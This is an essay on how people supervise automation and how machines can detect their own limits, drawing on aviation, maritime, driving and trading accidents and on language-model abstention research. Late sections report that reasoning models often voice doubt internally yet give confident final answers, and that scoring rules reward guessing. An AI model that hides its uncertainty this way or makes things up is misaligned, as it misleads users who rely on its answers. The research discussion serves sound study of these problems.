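| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (autopilot's limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right |

In the first three rows, the aircraft's bank hardly changes, while the wheel turns more than three times as far. By 10:13:10 the autopilot was using about 87% of the wheel movement available to it, and the aircraft was still almost level. After the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft rolled to the right faster and faster. The captain disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 because he wanted to lower the nose more quickly and regain speed. The aircraft then fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds and completed almost a full roll. He stabilised it at about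 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured.

The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The only signs in the cockpit that the situation was getting worse were the falling airspeed and the slowly turning control wheel. The captain didn't normally include the wheel in his instrument scan, and he didn't have his hands on it.

In *The 'Problem' with Automation* (1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman imagines this accident with the first officer flying instead of the autopilot. A competent first officer would probably have mentioned that the aircraft was pulling to the right, and later that the wheel had to be turned further and further to hold it level. The captain would have heard about the problem well before the first officer could no longer compensate. The autopilot did the same work without reporting any of this. Norman therefore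 blames poor feedback rather than too much automation. In his view, automation had reached an awkward intermediate stage where it was good enough to take over the normal work but not to handle every abnormality, or to keep people informed as a colleague would.

A simple alert, set to sound when the autopilot had used 80% of its available wheel movement, would have gone off at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. The machine would have detected the limit and handed over control while the aircraft was still nearly level.

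The NTSB gives more weight to what the captain did. His training manual recommended adding thrust, trimming the rudder and then disconnecting the autopilot. If he had flown by hand from the start, he would probably have felt how much force the aircraft needed. Flying by hand removes the automation, whereas Norman's remedy would make it report how much it is compensating. Either could have prevented this accident, but only Norman's would help an operator who hasn't yet realised there is a reason to take over.

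The autopilot hid the problem at first, but poor feedback doesn't explain the final minute. From about 10:14 the aircraft was banking to the right, and the attitude indicator, next to the airspeed indicator, showed this. The captain was so absorbed in the airspeed that he did not notice the bank until he disconnected the autopilot about 50 seconds later.

### Information that never becomes a warning

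Sometimes a machine's data contain evidence of a problem, but nothing turns that evidence into an alert that a person would act on. This happened on the Royal Majesty too. Raytheon, which made the GPS receiver, programmed it to mark its positions as invalid whenever it lost the satellite signals. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed receiver to send blank or unchanging positions, and did not program the autopilot to read the mark. For about 33 hours, the receiver sent positions marked as invalid and the autopilot steered by them.

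The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The NTSB concluded that such an alarm would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in supervising a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested that a later generation of automation should do the supervising.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, so the relevant information existed for only a few seconds. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it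 did not correctly predict that she would cross the car's path.

Uber's software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. But Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency response because they worried about false alarms. The car alerted the test driver 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to brake. She had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its lack of adequate measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

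It is hard to know whether a reasonable alert could have saved Herzberg. The system detected an object 5.6 seconds before the crash but had not yet identified a danger, and a car that sounded an alarm for every unclassified object would do so constantly. The car's one-second delay in acting is harder to defend. It made sense only if the driver was certain to catch whatever the car was slow to act on, and by then 25 years of experiments had shown that people don't do this reliably.

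Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, had much more time to catch its failure. On 1 August 2012 its trading system sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, technicians had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The new orders set off a disused program that was still on the eighth server, and the check that should have stopped this program once it had bought or sold enough shares no longer worked.

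The first evidence was 97 automatic emails that another of Knight's systems sent to staff from about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. The emails reported an error and named the disused program, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Knight later lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

Nobody at Knight had the job of watching for those emails, so it would be misleading to blame a lapse of attention. More vigilant staff might have caught the problem, but a rule that stopped the server from trading until someone had dealt with the error would have caught it too. The officers of the Royal Majesty might likewise have read two small abbreviations on a screen, but an alarm that kept sounding would have been much more dependable.

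### Skills that fade without use

All these explanations assume that the operator would recognise the problem if it came to their attention. Bainbridge argues in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can gradually take away that ability too.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable tries to remove them from the system, but leaves them the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and often little support for doing them. The two main jobs are checking that the automation works and, when it doesn't, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

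Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Experienced operators who move an industrial process to a new level make few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. Beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without practice, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so a former expert who has only been watching the automation may control the plant like a beginner. Losing this skill makes faults harder to recognise as well as to fix. If the output starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was poor.

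Taking over also requires knowledge of the plant. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by working with it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Even an expert needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

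Monitoring takes skill because the monitor has to know how the process should be behaving, which is difficult when, for example, the correct temperature changes throughout a batch. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Yet the designer may have brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for those decisions. Bainbridge calls this monitoring task impossible. Adding an alarm helps, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

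When an operator has to take over, something is usually wrong with the process. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but has had little practice. The most reliable automation gives operators the least practice, so Bainbridge concludes that its operators may need the greatest investment in training. She suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical.

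This is mainly a chain of reasoning, with experiments cited for some steps and general psychology or experience for others. The claim that people can't check a computer in real time seems too strong for many systems. The Royal Majesty's officers could have checked the GPS position against the one from Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, without repeating the autopilot's calculations. The Loran-C position was correct at the site of the grounding and apparently throughout the voyage.

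The reasons they failed to do this fit Bainbridge's argument rather well, because they had let a habit fade and had never acquired some of the knowledge they needed. The NTSB thought that after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have considered the traditional practice of using two independent sources unnecessary. They had learned to use the ship's navigation system on the job, without formal classroom or simulator training, and probably didn't know that the position alarm could miss a GPS failure.

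Flight 006 is weaker evidence. Its captain had flown more than 15,000 hours but had never had an engine fail in flight. He had practised engine failures in a simulator, but his airline, like the major US carriers, did not use simulators to train pilots to recover from unusual attitudes, such as a steep bank with the nose down. He used no rudder before he lost control. This is consistent with a lack of practice, but the NTSB attributed the accident to distraction and over-reliance on the autopilot. A clearer example of lack of practice is the loss of Air France 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude.

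### Is "complacency" the right word?

People often call it complacency when an operator misses a failure. The ASRS definition, which Gawron quotes, is self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance because someone wrongly assumes the system is in a satisfactory state. This definition combines a feeling, a behavior and a mistaken belief, which need not occur together. An anxious driver may check her car's automation too rarely because she is busy, and a self-satisfied driver may check it often.

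Some researchers have tried to measure complacency as a personality trait. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire with 20 statements, one of which is that cash machines save time compared with bank tellers. Prinzel and colleagues later gave it to 40 students, who then monitored an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Students with above-median scores did worse at monitoring, as expected, but also at tracking. If complacent people simply moved their attention from the automation to their manual tasks, their tracking should have been better. Complacency scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts. The complacency questionnaire may therefore measure general inattentiveness as much as trust in machines.

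In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argue that missing a failure doesn't prove that an operator was complacent. People with other work to do shouldn't watch a reliable machine all the time, and even an ideal monitor sometimes misses failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to compare how often operators check the machine with how often an ideal monitor would. In their 1993 experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues counted the malfunctions people detected but didn't measure how often people checked, so the results can't show whether they were complacent.

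A simple calculation illustrates the point. Suppose an operator checks a machine every T seconds. Each check costs c, in time taken from other work. Failures occur at an average rate of λ per second, and each one does damage worth k per second until the operator finds it. A failure is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 seconds before the next one. The total cost per second is therefore

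C = c/T + λkT/2

More frequent checks increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c / (λk))

If a check costs 1 unit, the machine fails once every 100 hours (λ = 1/360,000 per second) and a failure does 200 units of damage per second, the best interval between checks is √3,600, or 60 seconds. An operator who checks once a minute is then doing the job as well as possible.

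Suppose the machine also has a rare, unforeseen fault that is visible on the display for only 10 seconds. This ideal operator, who takes one brief look every 60 seconds, has a 10/60 chance of catching it, or about 17%.

If engineers make the machine a hundred times more reliable, the best interval between checks increases tenfold, to ten minutes, and the chance of catching the 10-second fault falls below 2%. This is still an improvement if the brief fault also becomes a hundred times rarer, because the number of faults the operator misses then falls by a factor of about 85. But an investigator who studies one of the few remaining misses will probably find that the operator hadn't looked for several minutes, and will be tempted to call that complacency.

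Infrequent checking is a good explanation for missing a brief failure, but it doesn't excuse the officers of the Royal Majesty. The failure they missed stayed on the screen for about 33 hours, so even one careful look at the receiver's status in each four-hour watch would have given them about eight chances to catch it.

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raise the more basic objection that people treat complacency as the cause of an outcome when it is only a label for it. Complacency is supposed to explain why a crew missed a failure, but the evidence that they were complacent is that they missed it. No observation could contradict such an explanation, and it gives a designer nothing to fix.

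Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reply in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that a large body of experiments supports such concepts and that they can be measured separately from performance. For example, researchers can track operators' eyes while the automation is still working, then test whether those who looked less often are more likely to miss a later failure. The explanation is not circular, because that prediction could be wrong.

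The reply seems right for experiments that measure checking directly. It is less convincing for accident reports, because there is usually no record of where people were looking, and the investigators already know the outcome. The Royal Majesty investigation is partly an exception. The second officer's testimony about the buoy is evidence that he relied too much on the GPS, and would be even if the ship had reached Boston safely. But if complacency means checking too rarely, it doesn't describe him or his colleagues very well, because they read the receiver every hour and still missed the two abbreviations on its screen.

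## Why do people who see a problem stop the automation late?

An operator who notices a problem must still judge whether the machine will handle it unaided, and whether stepping in would help, before deciding to stop the automation. In the Dutch automated-highway experiment, at least some of the drivers who did nothing seem to have watched the gap to the car ahead shrink.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

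Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars (2018) tried to separate seeing a hazard from acting on it in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They put 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, in a car that steered itself and followed another car round a Swedish test track at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the lead car swerved and revealed an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead.

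The first 30 drivers received short instructions to supervise the car, and nothing reminded them to do so. Their car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 had a car that neither braked nor warned them, but they were much better prepared. All of them got reminders when they looked away for too long. Sixty also had half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they had to brake or steer round them. Half of those 60 had to keep their hands on the wheel.

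Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, the reminders increased the time drivers spent looking at the road from 76% in the first group to 93%. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers and found that all but one watched the road continuously for the last two seconds. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 trained drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't have to.

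The experiment shows that reminders aren't enough to prevent all crashes, but they may prevent some. Everyone whose car failed to brake had reminders, so nobody knows how many would have crashed without them.

The drivers' expectations of the car seem to matter more. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and all rated their trust in its ability to handle the obstacle as high. None of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed. However, the drivers gave these ratings after the event, when those who had hit the rubbish bag had an obvious reason to say that they trusted the car. Another 25 drivers with high trust avoided the obstacle, so trust alone doesn't explain the crashes.

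Even an obvious mistake by the car didn't reliably teach people to step in. For 16 of the drivers, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the trip and stayed there for 8 to 18 seconds unless they steered back. Six did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

The 28% is not an estimate for public roads. The track had no other traffic, a safety driver sat in the back, and some drivers who crashed said that hitting the target in a controlled test was probably harmless. The study also did not compare the results with ordinary driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* made that comparison in a simulator, for cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later than in manual driving, but there was little sign that they first looked at the hazards later.

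### Anomalies and exceptions

*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) distinguishes anomalies from exceptions. An anomaly is behaviour of the process that departs from the standard or from what people expect. An exception is a judgement that the person or machine handling the anomaly isn't coping or won't cope as things develop. The drivers who crashed saw the anomaly, a bag lying in the road, but misjudged whether it was an exception. On China Airlines Flight 006, the anomaly was the engine's loss of power, and the exception was that the autopilot was running out of ways to compensate.

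Under management by exception, operators are supposed to leave anomalies alone and step in only for exceptions. To do that, they have to predict what the automation, or another person, is about to do. For example, a driver can see a bag in the road perfectly and still not know whether the car will brake.

Dekker and Woods studied how air traffic controllers would cope with such a job. Plans from the 1990s, known as free flight, would have let pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, with controllers stepping in only when necessary. No such system existed, so the researchers invented incidents that could happen in one. They used mocked-up handbook pages to teach the proposed rules to four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher (who plans and follows flights for an airline), then asked the group to solve each incident together over a still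 picture of a radar screen.

In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio near two crossing streams of traffic, just after reporting that it had started a climb. Its altitude reporting may have failed too. The group could not establish the aircraft's altitude and disagreed about whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport, circle, or carry on to its home base.

One controller proposed taking charge of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed. Another suggestion was to let the pilots continue but have them announce every manoeuvre, which would have overloaded a busy controller with messages. Taking charge of only the nearest aircraft seemed more manageable, but someone pointed out that nobody would know what the ones behind them were going to do. Someone else suggested broadcasting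 a warning, but they had little definite information to put in it. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another remarked that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their own collision displays.

Dekker and Woods conclude that the controllers are in a double bind, because their choices about when to step in, how many aircraft to control and how tightly to control them depend on each other. If they act early, they don't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so they have to restrict many, which slows traffic, adds to their own work and annoys pilots who see no reason for it. If they wait, they know which aircraft matter but have time to give detailed instructions to only a few, while the other aircraft fly their own paths around those few.

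Experience may not help much. After a late intervention nearly fails, controllers tend to act earlier. But when they intervene early, they can't find out whether they needed to, so they may gradually go back to waiting, until another close call. Dekker and Woods base this on conversations with practitioners, not on measurements.

Six people discussing a still picture found the decision hard even without a time limit, though their discussion can't show how often real controllers would act too late. The further claim that no training could remove the dilemma is an argument rather than a finding, and it may be too strong. In another of the invented incidents, the controllers found that telling aircraft in general where not to go was easier than directing each one, and was sufficient. Early action is much easier to justify when it takes little effort, and designers can help reduce that effort.

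### Why an alert comes too early or too late

One remedy is to have a computer decide when the controller should step in. A computer can measure the distance between aircraft and predict when they will get too close, but predicting whether the pilots will resolve the problem themselves is much harder. In practice, the computer therefore alerts the controller when a measurement crosses a threshold, and treats the anomaly as an exception.

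Suppose 100 pairs of aircraft a day end up on converging courses, and the pilots resolve 98 of these conflicts without help. An alert eight minutes before the aircraft would meet flags all 100, so 98 of the alerts are unnecessary. An alert at 90 seconds might flag only five, including the two that the pilots won't resolve, but the controller then has only those 90 seconds to find out what the pilots have already tried and do something better. An alert at any time in between still causes some unnecessary interruptions and still shortens the controller's time to act, because it doesn't measure how well the pilots are coping.

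Such an alert also abruptly hands the whole problem to a controller who wasn't involved before it sounded. Dekker and Woods would prefer a machine that continuously reports how hard it is working to keep things on target, much as Norman wanted the autopilot of Flight 006 to do. The operator would still have to decide how much difficulty is too much, but could start gathering evidence before having to take over.

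### When stepping in might make things worse

Operators may also hold back because they don't know how their actions will combine with the automation's. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 European Coal and Steel Community report on a newly automated strip mill at Hoogovens, a Dutch steelworks. Supervisors could see little of what the automatic process was doing and often couldn't tell whether to intervene or how. They were unsure how a manual correction would interfere with the automatic one, and frequently let faults escalate.

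Waiting may have been reasonable. If a computer is already correcting a strip that is too thick, and the supervisor corrects it as well, the strip may come out too thin. The supervisor then has a second fault and no easy way to tell whether they or the computer caused it.

Operators who notice a problem may work against the automation instead of disconnecting it because they don't understand what it is doing. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The copilot accidentally switched on the go-around mode, in which the autopilot makes the aircraft climb away from the ground. The pilots tried to continue the landing with the elevator while the autopilot used the pitch trim to climb. Both controls raise and lower the nose. On that version of the aircraft, the pilots could not override the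 autopilot by pushing against it. The nose rose until it pointed almost straight up, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The pilots had noticed that something was wrong, but according to Olson they couldn't work out what the autopilot was doing or that they should disconnect it.

Pilots can't always solve the problem by switching the automation off. In some landings in very poor visibility, people can't fly accurately enough by hand, so the pilot has to correct the automation by giving it new instructions. Olson cites a study of pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in which more than 75% of the problems they reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, not taking manual control. If typing the new instructions takes a minute, the pilot has to decide to intervene a minute sooner.

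### Gathering evidence uses up time

The longer an operator waits, the better the evidence about whether the automation is coping, and the less time remains to act if it isn't. A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the automation won't cope, c the cost of stepping in, and L the loss if the problem runs its course. Suppose that stepping in at once always works. Waiting until the answer is clear saves the unnecessary interventions, but a late intervention fails with probability q. On average, waiting is cheaper when

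p(c + qL) < c

If the automation fails to cope in one case out of 20 (p = 0.05) and one late intervention in ten fails (q = 0.1), waiting has the lower expected loss as long as the loss from a failed intervention is less than 190 times the loss from stepping in. With these odds, it makes sense to wait when the worst outcome is a spoiled batch of steel, but not when it is a mid-air collision. People who stop automation late aren't necessarily careless. They may be right to wait on most days, and then stop it late on the day it doesn't cope.

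The Volvo experiment provides a more detailed timeline. The times below come from the analysis by Pipkorn and colleagues, and the drivers' times are rounded medians.

| Seconds before the obstacle | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 | The obstacle first came into view over a crest. |
| 8 | The lead car hid it again. |
| 7.5 | Drivers looked visibly surprised. |
| 3.5 | The lead car began to swerve. |
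| 2.5 | The obstacle was in full view. |
| 1.9 | Drivers with low trust in the car began to steer. |
| 1.1 | Drivers with high trust began to steer. |

The lead car hid the obstacle for more than four seconds of the gap between surprise and steering, so most of that gap isn't hesitation. But drivers with high trust steered 0.8 seconds later than those with low trust, or about 16 metres further on at 70 km/h, even though both groups looked surprised at almost the same moment. About half of the drivers who crashed never steered. Late noticing may also have played some part. Among drivers with high trust, those who crashed seemed to show surprise later than those who didn't, although that difference could be due to chance.

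A driver who waits until the car has certainly left braking too late can't brake in time either. With hard braking on a dry road, at about 8 metres per second squared, a car needs roughly 24 metres to stop from 70 km/h, a distance it covers in 1.2 seconds at that speed. Until 1.2 seconds before the obstacle, the car could still stop in time, so the driver can't be certain that it won't. The typical driver with high trust acted just after that point. Steering could still work because the next lane was empty, which it might not be on a real road.

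On that track, braking unnecessarily would have done almost no harm. By the formula above, a driver who saw even a modest chance that the car would do nothing should have acted early. The drivers who crashed therefore probably put p close to zero, despite the training, rather than carefully weighing the consequences of braking.

### Does having to approve each action help?

Management by consent seems to avoid these problems, because an operator who hesitates only delays the action and doesn't have to take over a process already under way.

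*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, 78% of whom had been surprised by automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation acts only with their approval, mainly because it kept them in control. When time was short, the workload was high or the task wasn't critical, their preference shifted towards management by exception, in which the automation acts unless they object.

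Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether requiring pilots' consent before automation acts helps them catch bad actions. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, because either the clearance had incompatible goals or the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and so let the action go ahead. They did worse under time pressure, and particularly badly when the conflict lay in how the automation would carry out the clearance. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

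Olson gives an example of automation doing more than a pilot expects. In some aircraft, when the pilot selects a different runway, the flight computer also deletes all the altitude restrictions for the descent. This makes sense if the new runway means landing from the opposite direction, but if it is a parallel runway next to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to observe the restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they check the instruments only for the changes they asked for.

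Approval can also leave people less prepared to intervene afterwards. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that automatically loaded clearances sent by data link, a text connection between the ground and the cockpit. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the one they were at. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to act, or looked for a fault in the autopilot, which was flying to the altitude in the clearance.

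Olson and Sarter's experiment shows that required approval is a poor safeguard when the operator can't foresee what the approval will set off, a problem that also affects approval prompts for AI agents. They blame both poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Pilots detected the fewest conflicts under time pressure, which is also when the pilots in the survey were more willing to let the automation act without their approval. The experiment tested only management by consent, so it can't show whether pilots would have caught more or fewer of the conflicts under management by exception.

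## How can a machine tell that it has reached its limits?

Operators miss problems, and often act late on the ones they see, so designers have long tried to make machines detect problems themselves. One early success was in looms, which pass a crosswise thread, the weft, through lengthwise threads, the warp. A loom that keeps running after a thread breaks produces flawed cloth. According to Toyota's *Section 1. The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda*, the power loom Toyoda completed in 1897 stopped by itself when the weft broke or ran out. His 1905 model also stopped when a warp thread broke. Because nobody had to watch each machine constantly, one worker could run several.

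Toyota classes the 1905 loom as a "regular" power loom, although it could already stop itself. Toyoda's "automatic loom" was a separate, redesigned version. According to Toyota's *Section 3. Kiichiro Toyoda Invents the Automatic Loom*, it was first built as a prototype in July 1924 and could also change its own shuttle, the part that carries the weft.

A broken thread is easy for a machine to sense, though most limits are harder. In a typical device, each warp thread holds up a small piece of metal, which falls and trips the stop when the thread breaks.

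### Checks that designers can write in advance

The simplest check compares one measurement with a fixed threshold. For example, a motor might cut out at 120°C. The alert suggested earlier for Flight 006, at 80% of the autopilot's available wheel movement, would also use a fixed threshold. Such checks are cheap to build and easy to test, but the right threshold may vary with circumstances. A temperature that is normal under full load may indicate a fault when the motor is idling.

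A threshold check in software works only while the software is running. Engineers therefore add a watchdog timer, a separate counter that the main program has to reset at regular intervals, perhaps ten times a second. If the program freezes, the counter runs out and the watchdog restarts the computer or cuts the power. The watchdog doesn't detect wrong output, because software that calculates a bad steering angle will still reset the counter on time.

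A machine can catch wrong values by comparing several sensors that measure the same thing. If two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the machine can't tell which. With three, it can go by the majority. This fails when sensors share a fault. If two get stuck at the same reading, the machine will reject the correct reading from the third. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty stayed silent for a similar reason.

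Designers can also declare the full set of conditions that a system is meant for, its operational design domain, and have the software check whether those conditions still hold. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 draft of the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships, which would require a ship's systems to detect whether they are still within their design domain. If the ship left its operating envelope, it would have to enter a predefined fallback state and notify the crew and the operator.

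Some of these conditions are easy to check, such as a ship's own speed. But a ship has no instrument for checking that there is "nothing unusual in the harbour". Christensen and colleagues give the example of a flag that warns of divers. Collision-avoidance software that works from shapes and positions may steer around the flag but still pass too close to the divers.

Software that learns from examples adds another difficulty, because its limits depend on its training data and nobody has written them down. If a model learned to recognise ships from thousands of photographs, its designers may not know how well it works in fog until someone tests it in fog.

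### Detecting slow changes

Thresholds on single measurements don't catch gradual deterioration well. Suppose an automated inspector's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, like that of the aid in the smartphone experiment, and a computer counts its errors. On average, 100 inspections will contain 10 errors before the change and 15 after it. If the computer raises an alarm at 16 or more, it gives a false alarm in about 4% of normal runs but detects the decline only 43% of the time. With 400 inspections and an alarm at 51 or more errors, the false alarm rate is about the same and the detection rate rises to roughly 90%. Automatic counting avoids human boredom and the tendency to excuse the aid's errors, but it still takes several hundred inspections to detect this decline fairly reliably.

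The computer can keep a running total instead of waiting for a fixed number of inspections. It adds 0.875 for each error, subtracts 0.125 for each correct verdict, and never lets the total fall below zero. At a 10% error rate, the total tends to fall by an average of 0.025 per inspection, and at 15% it tends to rise by the same amount. The computer raises an alarm when the total passes a set level.

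Both methods require someone to find out which verdicts were wrong, which may happen weeks later or not at all. Engineers often monitor the inputs instead, for example by checking whether this week's photographs are darker than the ones the model learned from. This is only indirect evidence of errors, because a new lamp may change every photograph without causing any. The error rate can also rise even if the photographs stay the same, for instance when the factory changes its definition of a scratch.

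Detecting drift is also of little use unless it leads to a response. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that a system should get more autonomy only where each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a clearly assigned person to escalate to. They don't test this claim, but Knight Capital's 97 unread emails illustrate a signal with no planned action or assigned person.

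### How unsure is too unsure?

Learned models can usually attach a probability to their answers, so the machine can stop whenever an answer is too likely to be wrong. This check is more general than any list of conditions.

How likely is too likely depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the machine's next action is right, E the cost of an error and H the cost of handing over to a person. If a correct action costs nothing, carrying on costs (1 − p)E on average, and stopping costs H. The machine should therefore stop when (1 − p)E is greater than H, which is the same as

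p < 1 − H/E

A machine should hand over to the operator when the expected harm from an error exceeds the harm from a handover. This is Chow's rule, named after Chow's 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to answer. If an error is 20 times as harmful as a handover, the machine should stop whenever its probability of being right is below 95%.

| Cost of an error | Stop when the probability of being right is below |
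|---|---|
| 2 handovers | 50% |
| 5 handovers | 80% |
| 20 handovers | 95% |
| 100 handovers | 99% |

The rule needs well-calibrated probabilities. A well-calibrated model is right in 95% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 95%. Suppose an overconfident model gives 97% to a group of cases but is right in only 85% of them. If an error is 20 times as bad as a handover, the machine will carry on under the rule. Each of those actions is then as bad as 0.15 × 20 = 3 handovers on average, while stopping would have meant only one.

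To show which answers to stop, a model's probabilities must be calibrated and must also differ between easy and hard cases. A model that is right nine times out of ten and gives every answer a 90% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Engineers can correct poor calibration by comparing a model's probabilities with known results and rescaling them. But the correction may not carry over to other inputs, and a machine near its limits is likely to receive unfamiliar ones. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, rescaled the probabilities of small language models on one set of trivia questions and used them to decide which questions in another set to answer. With a 75% threshold, this scored worse than telling the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

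### Do language models decline when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets to see whether they decline to give a definite answer when they should. For example, an owner might ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting the background information from maths problems.

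The models declined almost every unanswerable question in one dataset and almost none in another. Size hardly helped, since a Llama model with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did about as well as one with 8 billion. Two models trained in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even in maths, where they were otherwise more accurate. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still ended with a definite answer. Instructions that described when to decline improved the results without causing many needless refusals.

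The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these results are a poor guide to the best models now. The finding about reasoning also rests on only two pairs of models, and another language model did the marking, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had checked. The gap between the reasoning and the final answer seems more likely to persist in newer models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states reflected whether a problem was solvable, but their answers often didn't indicate when it wasn't. In these cases the machine has some of the information it needs to detect its limit but doesn't report it.

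Later work has also separated questions that have no answer from questions whose answer a particular model can't find, which is the central distinction in *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026). *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found in five open models that detecting unanswerable questions required a different signal from detecting wrong answers. This limits Chow's rule. If someone asks why a living author died in 2019, a model may be quite sure of its answer, and a check on that confidence won't catch the false premise.

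Mixing up the two limits also makes tests harder to interpret. The model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) learned to say "I don't know" depending on how risky an error would be, so it also declines maths problems that are merely too hard for it. AbstentionBench labels such problems as answerable, so it counts a sensible stop as a mistake.

Developers may be able to test how a model handles rare concepts, where its knowledge is limited, by asking it about invented ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on invented concepts reliably indicates how it handles rare but real ones. This would be useful because invented concepts are easy to produce in large numbers and can't have appeared in the training data.

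### Can an instruction set the threshold?

Models may guess so often partly because of how developers score them. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one never penalises a guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such tests reward models for making things up. They propose stating a threshold, t, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns t. This scoring applies Chow's rule, so with t at 0.75, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

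Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models. According to Moon, the models declined to answer more often as the threshold t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored better by never answering.

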